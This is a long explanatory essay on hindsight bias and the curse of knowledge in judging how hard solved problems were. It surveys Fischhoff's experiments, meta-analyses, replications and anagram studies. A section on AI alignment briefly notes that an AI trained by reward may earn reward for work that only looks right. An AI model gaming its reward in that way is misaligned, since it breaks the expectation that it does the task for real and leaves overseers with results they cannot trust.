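# Judging in hindsight how hard a solved problem was

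## What it means to say how hard a solved problem was

People who already know the solution to a problem tend to misjudge how hard it was to find. Psychologists have studied versions of this error since the 1970s. It matters to anyone who has to judge past work in hindsight, such as a patent examiner deciding whether an invention was obvious at the time, or a researcher asking whether a run of successes means that the remaining problems will be solved too.

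The nine-dot puzzle is a small example of how a problem can look easy once it is solved. Nine dots sit in a square, in three rows of three, and the task is to draw four straight lines through all of them without lifting the pen. Most people keep their lines inside the square, where four are never enough. In the solution, the first line starts at a corner dot, runs along one side and continues one dot's spacing past the next corner. The second comes back diagonally through two dots until it is outside the square again. The third returns along the neighbouring side to the starting dot, and the fourth crosses the square diagonally. After seeing the solution, it seems obvious that the lines may leave the square, since no rule forbade it.

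*Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* (Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues, 2018) reports how often people who hadn't seen the answer solved this puzzle. The participants were young adults, who got a sheet of paper and a time limit. In the first minute, 6% of them solved it. The rest later got up to five more minutes, and between 20% and 37% of them succeeded, depending on the group. So roughly 60 to 75% of newcomers still had no answer after six minutes. The researchers rightly left out nine people who already knew the puzzle, since they could no longer show how hard it is to solve without knowing the answer, and the same is true of anyone who has just read the answer.

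### Hard for whom, with what, and when

The 6% figure is for young adults with a pen and one minute. It will be different for other people or a longer time limit. Difficulty in general is relative in this way. In the philosophical paper *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein (2019) starts from the widely accepted point that nothing is difficult in itself, only for some person or class of people. Climbing Everest sounds difficult in itself because everyone assumes the climber is human. Paganini's caprices were easy for the virtuoso Jascha Heifetz, are hard for most professional violinists, and are out of reach for nearly everybody else.

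Philosophers disagree about what difficulty is. Gwen Bradford holds that an activity is difficult to the degree that it requires intense effort. Von Kriegstein criticises her account, accepting effort as one kind of difficulty but arguing that a low chance of success is another. In his example, a dying boy asks his father to chop down a tree and build a bonfire with it, and asks his mother to hit two home runs in her weekend softball game. The father's task is exhausting, but he knows how to do it. The mother will try no harder than she does every weekend, and she will probably fail. People call both tasks difficult, but someone who asks how difficult a task is without saying which kind of difficulty they mean can get opposite answers that are both honest.

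A problem's difficulty is the effort or time that a specified solver would need to solve it with specified methods at a specified date, or that solver's chance of success. The solver, methods and date matter because changing any of them can change the difficulty.

To say how hard a problem was, we first have to say for whom, and psychologists often do this by testing a sample of people. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, measured how hard 40 trivia questions were for students by using the answers of 100 students from the same pool. The share who got a question right ranged from 2% to 89%, and the measure didn't depend on anyone's opinion of which questions were hard. Research problems rarely allow this, because there are seldom a hundred equally qualified people who have never heard the answer.

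How hard a problem is depends just as much on the method used. In a well-known riddle, water lilies double in area every day and take 60 days to cover a lake, and the solver has to say on which day they cover half of it. Calculating forwards from day 1 takes a long time, and many people jump to 30, which is wrong. Working backwards from day 60 takes one halving and gives day 59. The two methods require very different amounts of work, and a newcomer can't tell from the wording which end to start from. Webb, Little and Cropper (2016), in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*, gave university students classic riddles of this sort with four minutes for each, and the students solved about half.

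People forget that a claim about how hard a problem was needs a date. Von Kriegstein discusses simple sums that one can do either with pencil and paper or with a calculator, an example he takes from the philosopher Doug Portmore. Suppose a clerk in 1950 has to multiply a page of a hundred pairs of four-digit numbers by hand. Each pair takes 16 single-digit multiplications, so the page takes 1,600, plus carrying and adding. If the clerk gets one product in a hundred wrong on average, the chance of a faultless page is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In 1980 a clerk with a pocket calculator finishes the same page in perhaps half an hour, with fewer slips. A manager who set aside a whole morning for the job in 1950 and one who set aside half an hour in 1980 were both right, because the calculator had made the job easier.

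People may once have overrated the difficulty of a problem that is routine today, but its being routine now doesn't show that they did. Showing that takes separate evidence about how hard the problem was at the time.

### Three meanings of "it was easy"

Someone who says that a solved problem "was easy" may mean any of three things. The first is that it took little effort, and the evidence for that is the hours, budgets and failed attempts of the people who did the work. The second is that a well-informed person, asked beforehand, would have expected somebody to find the solution, and perhaps to find it in that way. The evidence for that is what well-informed people predicted at the time, not how long the work took. The third is only that the solution would be easy to repeat now, which anyone can check by repeating it.

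A problem is often hard in one of these senses and easy in another. The father's bonfire takes great effort, but any neighbour could have predicted that he would manage it. The few people who solved the nine dots in the first minute spent hardly any effort, but beforehand any one of them would have seemed unlikely to succeed. Breaking the copy protection on DVDs was easy to repeat. Once a few programmers had worked out how to do it, people who couldn't have followed their work did it too, by running a tool.

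Ease of repetition is the simplest of these to observe, which is probably why people so often use it in place of the others. Given a minute to solve the nine-dot puzzle, 94% of newcomers failed. A reader who has seen the answer can redraw it in ten seconds, but only because they no longer have to find it, so they may easily underestimate how hard the puzzle was for the newcomers.

### Hindsight bias and the curse of knowledge

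Two errors make this slide hard to resist.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable or inevitable after learning it than one would have beforehand. The review *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 put Barack Obama's chance of winning the presidency at about 60%. After Obama won in November, the voter decided that the chance in August must have been at least 80%.

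Roese and Vohs divide hindsight bias into three levels. At the lowest, memory shifts, and the voter recalls having said 80%. The next is inevitability, the belief that the outcome had to happen. The highest is foreseeability, the belief that one personally knew it would. They note that the evidence for separating the levels is still sparse, but the separation is useful for judging solved problems because an accurate memory doesn't rule out the other two levels. A mathematician may remember having called a problem hopeless and still feel, after seeing the proof, that it was bound to be found. Looking up the old letter would correct a false memory, but not necessarily the feeling of inevitability.

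Learning from how things turned out is still reasonable. Roese and Vohs use a malpractice case to show when it is appropriate. A physician looks at a patient's X-ray and sees no tumour, but a later X-ray shows one plainly. A doctor treating the patient now should use both films, but we should not fault the first physician for missing in the early film what only the later one made visible. Likewise, the solution to a problem is an excellent guide to the next attempt, but it misleads us about how the problem looked before it was solved.

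The curse of knowledge is the failure of people who know something to allow fully for what it is like not to know it. The term reached economics through Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, who also gave it a simple formula. Suppose an informed person has to guess what a less informed person will predict. The guess should equal the prediction that the less informed person would really make, since the extra information is irrelevant to it. Camerer and his co-authors model what happens instead as a mixture:

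guess = w × (informed forecast) + (1 − w) × (uninformed forecast)

The weight w measures the curse. Suppose students who have seen only a company's past accounts predict earnings of $3.00 a share, and the company earns $4.00. Someone who knows about the $4.00 and has to guess what the students predicted should answer $3.00. If they answer $3.40, then w is 0.4, because the guess has moved four tenths of the way from the students' prediction to the actual earnings. At w = 0 there is no curse, and at w = 1 the guesser behaves as if everybody had the same information. Finding w is awkward in practice because it requires a forecast collected from people who really didn't know the outcome.

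Hindsight bias makes people misjudge how they themselves viewed an outcome before they knew it. With the curse of knowledge, they misjudge other people who lack what they know. Someone who reads the answer to the nine-dot puzzle can easily make both errors, thinking "I would have seen that coming" and "any bright student would get that."

Many psychologists don't separate hindsight bias from the curse of knowledge this way. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* (Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein, 2016) uses the terms interchangeably, and *Targeting cognitive biases to improve social cognition and social emotional health* (Birch, Stewardson and colleagues, 2025) treats hindsight bias as a classic example of the curse of knowledge. Camerer and colleagues distinguish them more, using hindsight bias for the version that arises when people try to recover their own earlier view. Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein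 describe an eleven-year-old, John, who knows that his parents leave the Christmas presents and can't understand why his six-year-old sister believes in Santa Claus. In the narrower usage, his bafflement is the curse of knowledge, and if he also insisted that he had seen through the story himself at six, that would be hindsight bias.

The choice matters because the remedies differ. One's own earlier view may survive in a notebook or an email. To learn what a problem is like for people who don't have the answer, one has to watch some of them work on it or find records they left.

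### AI alignment and two rival inferences

A current dispute about AI alignment depends on this kind of judgment. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. The problem comes from how developers build these systems. They train a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, on enormous amounts of text and then reward the kinds of answers they prefer. They don't write the rules it uses to answer questions, so they have to test it to find out what it ends up pursuing. A person can often judge a short factual answer by reading it. That check is weaker for a long piece of software that no one on the staff can follow, and work that only looks right may earn the same reward as correct work.

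Developers have made real progress on parts of this. Current models follow plain-language instructions far more reliably than the models of 2020 did. People draw two opposed conclusions from such progress:

- Much has been solved, so alignment is easier than feared.
- What was solved was never the hard part, so the progress says little about what remains.

Each is a claim about the past as well as the future. The first is true only if people had expected the solved problems to be hard, since otherwise solving them is no surprise. The second is true only if people had expected the difficulty to lie elsewhere. Either may be right, or right about some problems and wrong about others.

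Hindsight can distort judgments of both effort and difficulty, because a method that works looks obvious afterwards. One person may conclude that success took little effort and that further success will too. Another may conclude that the problem was always trivial, even if they called it hard five years earlier. Asking either person what they remember won't do much to settle how hard the problem was.

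A fair test treats both inferences alike and takes four steps. Their order matters because anyone who starts by asking what a success shows will have to fill in the earlier expectations from memory, which introduces the bias.

1. Reconstruct the earlier view. Find out what the solvers knew at the time, which methods they had, and which approaches looked promising to them, including those that later failed.
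2. Gather evidence of difficulty from before the solution, such as written predictions and records of failed attempts.
3. Calculate what the solution shows. If both sides expected a success, it can't do much to decide between them, however impressive it was. One that only one side expected counts for more.
4. Apply the result to what remains, which means asking how far the open problems resemble the solved ones. A problem that people can check by reading the output may be a weak guide to one where they can't.

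## How knowing an outcome changes what seems to have been foreseeable

Filling in earlier expectations from memory would do little harm if people could ignore the outcome when they tried. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested whether they can in the early 1970s, as part of his doctoral research at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a medical journal's reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

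### Fischhoff's three experiments

In the first experiment, students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage was about the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and it gave reasons to expect either side to win. The Gurkhas numbered only about 12,000, but they were brave, the mountains suited their raids, and the older British commanders had learned to fight on plains. Other passages covered a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two patients in psychotherapy. Each passage came with four possible outcomes, and the students divided 100% among them according to how likely they thought each had been.

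Fischhoff split the students at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. The other four read the same passage with one more sentence, which gave one of the outcomes as what had really happened. Only one ending was true, so three of these four groups got a false one. The average answers on the Gurkha war, from 100 students with 20 in each group, were:

| Ending the students read | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate without a peace settlement | Stalemate with a peace settlement |
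|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 21.3% | 32.3% | 12.3% |
| British victory | 57.2% | 14.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% |
| Gurkha victory | 30.3% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 25.7% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 9.9% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 33.0% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

In every column, the highest figure comes from the group that read that ending. The British really won, but students who read that the Gurkhas had won thought a Gurkha victory much more likely than students who read no ending did. In all 24 comparisons like this, across all the passages and classes, students who read an ending gave it a higher probability than students who read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Only about 2% of those who read an ending called it certain by giving it 100%.

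The change can also be expressed in odds. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, or odds of about 0.51 to 1. Those who read that the British won gave it 57.2%, or about 1.34 to 1, so the ending multiplied the odds by 2.6. The average factor over the 24 comparisons was about 2, and it tended to be larger for outcomes that had looked unlikely. The probability given to one ending of the Atlanta story rose from 11.2% to 30.6%, a factor of 3.5 in odds, while the probability given to another rose from 43.8% to 50.8%, a factor of 1.3.

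The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students in another class rated the relevance of each sentence about the Gurkha war on a seven-point scale. The sentence about British officers learning caution only after sharp reverses averaged 4.28 among students given no ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory, and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. Anyone who reviews a case for clues that people should have noticed is liable to let the outcome influence which clues seem relevant in the same way.

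Raising an estimate after learning the outcome can be correct. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives an example in which someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, putting each ball back. The first four are two red and two blue, so the chance of blue on the fifth draw looks like 50%. The fifth ball is blue, so the estimate should now go up. If the person started by treating every mix as equally likely, it goes from 3/6 to 4/7, or about 57%. A student who reads that the Gurkhas won may likewise have learned something about mountain warfare. But it would be a mistake to say that the chance of blue had looked like 57% before the fifth draw.

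Fischhoff's second experiment tested for that mistake. He had eighty new students read the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. On average, they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 percentage points more likely than the first experiment's students who had read no ending. Students who had been free to use the ending had rated it 10.8 points more likely, and the difference between the two increases was small enough to be chance. For one of the therapy patients, students who had read no ending gave one of the four possible outcomes a 34.4% chance. Those who read that it had happened, and tried to ignore this, gave it 52.8%.

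The third experiment tested the curse of knowledge in the narrower sense by asking 94 students to guess how students at other universities, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who didn't. Their guesses about other people were much like the guesses that students in the second experiment had made about themselves, and Fischhoff concluded that people judge what others would have thought by asking what they themselves would have thought. If so, asking an expert how a problem looked to "the field" will not avoid the expert's own hindsight bias.

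### Forecasts of Nixon's trips

The students in these experiments had no earlier forecasts to remember. To study students who did, Fischhoff and his colleague Ruth Beyth used President Nixon's visits to China in February 1972 and to the Soviet Union that May. Before the trips, they asked students to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once, or the United States and the Soviet Union agreeing on a joint space programme. They didn't tell the students that there would be a follow-up.

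Between two weeks and several months later, they asked the students to recall the probabilities they had given. Students who couldn't remember a figure were to give the one they would have given on the eve of the trip. The students then marked which events they thought had happened. In all, 119 students answered both times.

About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. For events they thought had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is not far from the 50% that chance would produce. On the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the answers, an event that a student had put at 20%, and that then happened, was remembered as about 61%. Some of the points behind that line rest on five judgments or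 fewer.

These errors removed surprises from the students' memories. The students believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened. But in their remembered forecasts, almost nothing they had put below 30% had come true. Fischhoff and Beyth explain that this is bad for learning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50%. The forecaster will resolve to be readier for events with a 50% chance, and the next 30% event will be just as surprising. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence retells the experiment for intelligence analysts and adds that they rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following.

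Making a forecast beforehand did little to reduce the students' hindsight bias, since they had to recall the forecast from memory. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had made no forecast what they would have predicted, and found about the same bias.

### Two designs and three components

Researchers still use both set-ups. Roese and Vohs call the Nixon set-up the memory design, because each person tries to recall an earlier answer. The bias is the remembered figure minus the original one, so a student who said 30% and remembers 45% has a bias of 15 percentage points. They call the Gurkha war set-up the hypothetical design, because people who know the outcome have to imagine not knowing it. No one in this design gives an earlier answer, so researchers measure the bias as the difference between two groups' averages and can't tell how biased any individual was.

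A mathematician who worked on a problem for years before somebody solved it is like the Nixon students, who had formed a view before they knew the outcome. A student who meets the problem and its proof in the same lecture is more like the readers of the Gurkha passage, and has no earlier view to recall.

A study's design also limits which components of hindsight bias it can detect. Only the memory design can detect distorted memory, because it has an original answer to compare with the recalled one. Either design can detect inevitability, which researchers also measure directly by asking people whether they agree that no other outcome was possible under the circumstances. To measure foreseeability, they ask whether people agree with statements about prediction, such as that a stock's performance was easy to predict when someone bought it.

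People can believe that an outcome was inevitable without believing that it was foreseeable, and vice versa. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias: On Being Wise after the Event*, cite a study of Leipzig's bid for the Olympics, whose outcome people saw as both inevitable and unforeseeable. That combination suits anyone who shares the blame, since "nobody could have stopped it" and "nobody could have known" are both excuses. Roese and Vohs propose that how foreseeable an outcome seems depends on whether people had control over it. People tend to say that they could not have foreseen a setback of their own, while bystanders tend to say that they knew it would happen. Researchers whose own approach failed may therefore disagree with onlookers about how foreseeable the failure was, even if both remember the facts correctly.

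### How large the effect is

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 122 studies, found an average correlation of r = .17 between knowing the outcome and the answers people gave. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.03, so knowing the outcome accounted for about 3% of the variation in those answers.

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a mean effect size, d, of .39, with a 95% confidence interval from .36 to .42. The effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. If estimates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a d of .39 is a shift of about 8 points. If answers follow a bell curve, about 65 of every 100 people who know the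 outcome would give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

The two results are closer than they look, because an r of .17 converts to a d of about .35 for groups of equal size. Both are modest average shifts that are easy to miss in any one person.

A modest shift can still change decisions that depend on a threshold. For example, an official might have to call an invention obvious if a skilled person would have had a better than even chance of finding it. If the official would have said 46% without knowing about the invention, a shift of 8 points turns a "no" into a "yes". If the official would have said 20%, the same shift doesn't change the decision. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated the share of people who might decide differently because of the bias. Their minimum was zero, and their maximum ranged from 7% to 27%,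 depending on how familiar the task was and what people learned about the outcome.

The size of the effect also depends on the material. Both meta-analyses found larger effects with almanac questions, such as the height of a tower, and Guilbault and colleagues found smaller ones with real events and case histories. Judging a solved research problem is more like judging a case history, so an average that includes almanac questions may overstate the effect for research problems. The average may also be too high because 83 of the 95 studies were published, and journals have tended to prefer positive results.

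### Replications of the 1975 study

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, also ran a very close replication of Fischhoff's second experiment, in which students tried to answer as if they didn't know the outcome. With 890 participants, they found the bias again, and their average effect (d = 0.60) was larger than in the meta-analyses.

Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study of Fischhoff (1975)*, tested 431 people in Brazil and did not find hindsight bias. The answers of people who knew an outcome did not differ significantly from those of people who didn't. The researchers had preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data. When they pooled all their comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was in the expected direction but small (d = 0.12).

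The replication atlas of FORRT, a group that promotes open research practices, lists a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, as another failure. However, it may report the same data as the Brazilian study. Their titles are closely similar, both look at symptoms of depression, and the sentence the atlas quotes from Pinto matches one in Seda and colleagues' abstract almost word for word. It is safer to count the two as one failure until somebody shows that they are independent.

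The Brazilian study was probably large enough to detect an effect as large as the one that Chen and colleagues found (d = 0.60), but it could easily have missed an average one (d = 0.39). Fischhoff's design needs five groups for each story, so if the 431 people were spread evenly, each group had about 86. To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.60 in a single comparison, a study needs about 44 people in each group. A d of 0.39 takes about 103. A d of 0.12 takes about 1,090, so a study of this size would usually miss it. The lack of a significant result is therefore weak evidence that there is no bias at all, but fairly good evidence that the bias in this sample was well below 0.60.

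The stories may explain part of the gap. Even in Fischhoff's own second experiment, the Gurkha war story showed the bias only weakly. Students who were told that the British had won, and tried to ignore it, gave a British victory a probability of 29.8%, compared with 29.4% among students who had read no ending. For a Gurkha victory and for a stalemate without peace, students who were told the outcome gave it a slightly lower probability than those who weren't. Only the estimate for a stalemate with a peace settlement rose clearly, from 12.4% to 21.2%. In the other three stories, 11 of 12 comparisons were in the expected direction. Fischhoff attributed the weak results to sampling error, but some stories may produce less bias, particularly in translation or for readers who know little about the setting.

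Participants may also interpret the instruction differently. One may take it as a request to ignore the ending, while another assumes the researchers included the ending because they meant it to be used. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters. The bias is probably real, given how many studies have found it, but its size varies too much for anyone to correct a judgment by subtracting a fixed number of points.

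### Why knowing the outcome has this effect

Fischhoff considered several explanations that researchers still debate. One is anchoring, which means starting from a number that comes easily to mind and adjusting it too little. Someone who hears that the British won may begin at 100%, look for reasons to go lower and stop too early. Fischhoff and Beyth applied the same idea to memory. A person trying to recall a forgotten forecast starts from how likely the event seems now. If the forecast was 30% and the event now seems 70% likely, the remembered forecast will fall between the two. The formula for the curse of knowledge in the previous section describes the same kind of mixture.

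Another explanation is that learning the outcome changes what people know about the case, so they can no longer return to their earlier view of it. Fischhoff thought this best explained why his students were so unaware of the effect, because people make sense of new information without noticeable effort. The changed ratings of relevance fit this explanation well. He also compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards from the exit, which can hide the places where someone coming from the entrance would have got lost.

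The two explanations predict different things when people never learn the answer itself. They should then be unable to anchor on it, but updated knowledge could still distort their memory. Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur tested this in 2023. Three of them also took part in *Hindsight bias through knowledge updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a changed procedure. According to the 2025 paper, people's memories of their earlier estimates in the 2023 work moved towards the truth even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same kind. Suppose someone guesses that a Norwegian town has 90,000 inhabitants and then reads the true figures for several other Norwegian towns, all lower than expected. They may remember having guessed 70,000, although nobody has told them the first town's population.

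Participants in the 2023 work also got better at estimating new objects. On this account, hindsight bias is partly a by-product of learning. That makes it harder to avoid, because the people who understand a subject best have also changed the most since before they understood it. Anchoring may still add to the effect when people do know the answer.

Another explanation for hindsight bias is that people treat the ease of explaining an outcome as a sign that it was predictable. Roese and Vohs describe experiments in which people had to list either two or ten reasons for what happened. Two reasons come to mind more easily than ten, and people who listed two showed more hindsight bias, even though they had fewer reasons to find the outcome likely. When people instead listed reasons why something else might have happened, struggling to find ten made the real outcome seem more foreseeable. The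 effect disappeared when the researchers led people to attribute the ease or difficulty to something irrelevant, such as the lighting in the room. A clear textbook explanation could also make an outcome seem more foreseeable to a reader.

### When surprise shrinks or reverses the bias

People can also use their surprise as evidence of what they had expected. Someone astonished by an outcome may reason that they can't have expected it, and so give a low figure for their earlier estimate. This shrinks the bias if they would otherwise have put the figure too high. If the astonishment is strong enough, the remembered figure can fall below the original, which reverses the bias.

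The Nixon study contains a reversal. In one class of 41 students who forecast both trips, about 60% mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had not happened. Fischhoff and Beyth offer two explanations, which the study's data can't distinguish. They point out that the trips were notable mainly for what failed to happen, since many observers had expected more concrete results. The students may have remembered being surprised that an agreement never came, and concluded that they must have thought it likely. Alternatively, they may have forgotten that Nixon could still have cancelled when they made their forecasts, which would have ruled out all the outcomes, and so overestimated how likely everything had seemed.

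Surprise does not always reduce hindsight bias. It also makes people look for an explanation, and Roese and Vohs conclude from a number of studies that a surprising outcome can increase the bias if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. If they don't find one, the outcome still seems strange and nothing makes it look inevitable. Two people equally surprised by the same event can therefore differ in how foreseeable it later seems to them, which may be why experiments on surprise have had the mixed results that Blank and colleagues report.

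Solved problems are hard to judge in hindsight because the solution often explains the outcome. A mathematician who hears that someone has proved a famous conjecture may be amazed, and may even exaggerate that day how hopeless the problem had seemed. After a month of studying the proof, the mathematician sees how the steps fit together and is no longer amazed. The same person could then say that the result had been within reach for years.

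## How knowing a solution changes estimates of difficulty

A mathematician who says a result had been within reach for years means roughly that a competent person could have found it without much trouble. Psychologists have tested claims like this with puzzles, because they can time people who don't know the answer and compare their times with other people's guesses.

### Anagrams and felt ease

The National Research Council's *Illusions of Comprehension, Competence, and Remembering* (1994) describes anagram experiments that the psychologists Larry Jacoby and Colleen Kelley reported in 1987. People solved anagrams such as FSCAR and then rated how hard each one would be for others. They mostly relied on their own experience, so the faster they had solved an anagram, the easier they rated it. This usually works. Koriat and Bjork (2005) summarise a later study by the same two psychologists,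 in which people who had just solved an anagram predicted its difficulty for others quite well.

How easily someone solved an anagram is a poor guide to how hard others will find it when something other than the anagram made it easy. Jacoby and Kelley had some people first read a list of words that included the solutions to half of the anagrams. They solved that half faster and rated it as easier for others than equally hard anagrams whose solutions they hadn't read. The list should have made no difference to these ratings, because the people they were estimating difficulty for had not seen it.

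Felt ease is the impression, on reading a solution, that the problem was simple. Jacoby and Kelley tried to stop a similar impression from affecting people's ratings of how easy anagrams would be for others. They warned one group that reading a solution in a list beforehand makes its anagram easier to solve, but this group still rated those anagrams as easier. Another group got the same warning and also had to say, before each rating, whether they recognised the solution from the list. This group's ratings did not differ between anagrams whose solutions they had read and the rest. A general warning may fail because people also need to know which of their judgments to correct.

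Nussinson and Koriat (2008), in *Correcting experience-based judgments*, repeated the comparison with 48 American students at the University of Haifa. Reading a solution beforehand cut the median solving time from 4.3 seconds to 2.5. Students rated difficulty on a scale from 1 to 255. Those who got no warning gave an average rating of 95 to anagrams whose solutions they had read and 112 to the rest. Those who got the warning and the recognition question gave 114 to anagrams they thought they recognised and 118 to the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

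The correction was probably less complete than those figures suggest. The students recognised only 71% of the words they had read and wrongly recognised 22% of the words they hadn't, so each of their two groups of anagrams mixed read and unread words. Even if nobody corrected their ratings, this mixing would shrink a 17-point gap to about 8. When Nussinson and Koriat sorted the anagrams by what the students had actually read, the warned group still rated the familiar ones about 12 points easier, which was not significantly different from the unwarned group's 17. They suggest that the extra task students had to do on every trial left less attention for correcting the ratings.

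In the extra task, students saw two equally hard anagrams and quickly chose which would be harder for other people. They chose the first anagram 47% of the time when its solution was new to them, but only 40% of the time when they had read it or thought they had. The drop was about as large for warned students as for unwarned ones. The warned students had adjusted their considered ratings, but the familiar anagrams apparently still felt easier to them. Similarly, a reviewer who allows for hindsight in a written report may forget to do so in a quick remark.

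Jacoby and Kelley also showed some people each answer immediately before its anagram, such as SCARF and then FSCAR. These people had no chance to solve the anagram themselves, so they had to judge its difficulty by rules, such as that rare words are harder to find. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the time other people took to solve the anagrams. The ratings were less accurate than those of people who had read the list beforehand and then solved the anagrams, even though the list had distorted those people's experience.

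The people who used rules were poor at telling which anagrams were harder than others, which is a different error from finding everything too easy. A student who sees a theorem and its proof on the same page is in a similar position and may also rely on rules, perhaps that a short proof was easy to find. Such a rule could be right, but someone would have to check it against how long proofs took to find.

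People who have struggled with a problem may judge its difficulty better, even after they learn the answer. In *GTIDHNIHS*, Hom and Ciaramitaro (2001) compared people who saw the solutions to anagrams after working on them with people who saw the solutions without trying the anagrams first. Those who had not tried them judged the anagrams easier.

### Songs, puzzles and pictures

In 1990 the psychologist Elizabeth Newton asked students to choose a well-known song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm on a table. The tappers estimated that listeners would identify the song 50% of the time. The listeners, who hadn't seen the list, succeeded 2.5% of the time. A tapper imagines the whole tune, with voices and instruments, while the listener hears only knocks. To estimate well, the tapper has to realise that the listener's experience differs and judge by how much. The twentyfold error is unusually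 large, probably because tapping removes nearly everything that makes a song recognisable.

In a study closer to the situation of reading a solution, Goranson (1976) gave people the answers to puzzles, asked them to act out solving each puzzle as if they didn't know its answer, and had them estimate how long it would take. According to the National Research Council, they vastly underestimated the time compared with a group that really tried to solve the puzzles. Someone who retraces a known solution has no reason to try the wrong approaches, which may take up most of the time in a real attempt. Goranson worried that teachers who made this mistake would think their students slow. He recommended frequent tests, individual tutorials and looking at students' lecture notes, all of which let teachers observe the difficulty directly.

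In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) measured how much of the error in judging a problem's difficulty comes from knowing the answer. They gave 14 students up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle that needed one insight. Six solved it, and the average time was 422 seconds, counting each failure as the full 600. Another 99 students guessed how long a solver would take. Their average guess was 281 seconds if they didn't know the solution and 216 if they did.

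Students who knew the solution guessed 206 seconds below the solvers' average time, but those who didn't know it also guessed 141 seconds below, so hindsight explains only about a third of the first group's error. The researchers paid more for longer guesses but nothing for a guess that exceeded the solver's real time, which gave cautious students a reason to guess low and may explain part of the remaining error. The difference between the two groups is better evidence than either group's distance from the average, which was calculated from only 14 solvers.

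In another experiment, 66 students watched clips that alternated between two photographs with one difference, such as a helicopter's shadow that came and went. Only 20% of those who had to find the difference themselves spotted it. Students who hadn't been given the answer guessed that 30% of their classmates would spot it, and students who had been given it guessed 58%.

Among the students without the answer, the 13 who found the difference guessed 63%. The 53 who didn't find it guessed 22%, which was nearly right. So students who solved the problem unaided overestimated its ease at least as much as those who had read the answer. Their guess is easier to defend, though, because each had seen one success, their own, while students who had only read the answer had no such evidence. Someone who treats every success rate as equally likely and then sees one success should estimate two-thirds.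 In research, people often ask the person who solved a problem how hard it was, and that person is also judging from a single success.

People do not seem to expect that knowing a solution will make their estimates worse. When the researchers offered the answer for 50 cents before the students made their guesses, 19 of the 66 bought it. The buyers guessed 55% on average and none earned anything for accuracy, while those who declined earned an average of $1.49. In the puzzle experiment, 33 of 53 other students chose to have their pay depend on a guesser who knew the solution. Anyone who picks an expert to assess a past problem may make the same mistake, because knowing the solution well looks like a qualification.

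Knowing the answer can also help people judge difficulty. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that a trivia answer may be so surprising that a person realises few others would know it, whereas the solution to an insight problem tends to seem obvious. Even with trivia the benefit isn't guaranteed, since Tullis and Feder found that students' own knowledge consistently distorted their estimates of what novices would know. The bias toward underestimating difficulty is likely to be strongest when a solution is short and easy to follow but hard to think of.

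### Remembering one's own chance of success

In these experiments, people judged how others would do. Ash and Wiley (2008), in *Hindsight Bias in Insight and Mathematical Problem Solving*, instead asked students to judge their own chances before they tried a problem, and a week later asked them to recall those judgments.

Each student read eight problems without trying to solve them. Four were mathematical problems that took several steps, such as one about a camping trip, in which students had to pick out the chart entries for the three people going. The other four were insight problems, which tend to mislead people at first. In one, about a row of six glasses, the solution is to pour the second glass into the fifth. For each problem, students marked a line 7.3 cm long to show how likely they thought they were to solve it in three minutes. They also rated how important each part of the problem,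 such as each glass, would be. Then they had three minutes to solve it.

In the first experiment, the researchers then explained every solution step by step. In the second, they sent the students home without showing them any solutions. All the students returned a week later and tried to mark the lines in the same places as before.

Ash and Wiley wanted to compare successes and failures by the same people, so they analysed only students who had solved at least one problem of each type and failed at least one of each. That left 25 of the 51 students in the first experiment and 30 of the 48 in the second. The average change in the remembered chance of success, in centimetres, was:

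| Problem and result | Solutions shown afterwards | No solutions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical, solved | +0.82 | +1.07 |
| Mathematical, failed | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Insight, solved | +0.70 | +0.56 |
| Insight, failed | +0.66 | −0.60 |

Solving a problem was enough to make students remember being more confident than they had been, whether or not anyone showed them the solution.

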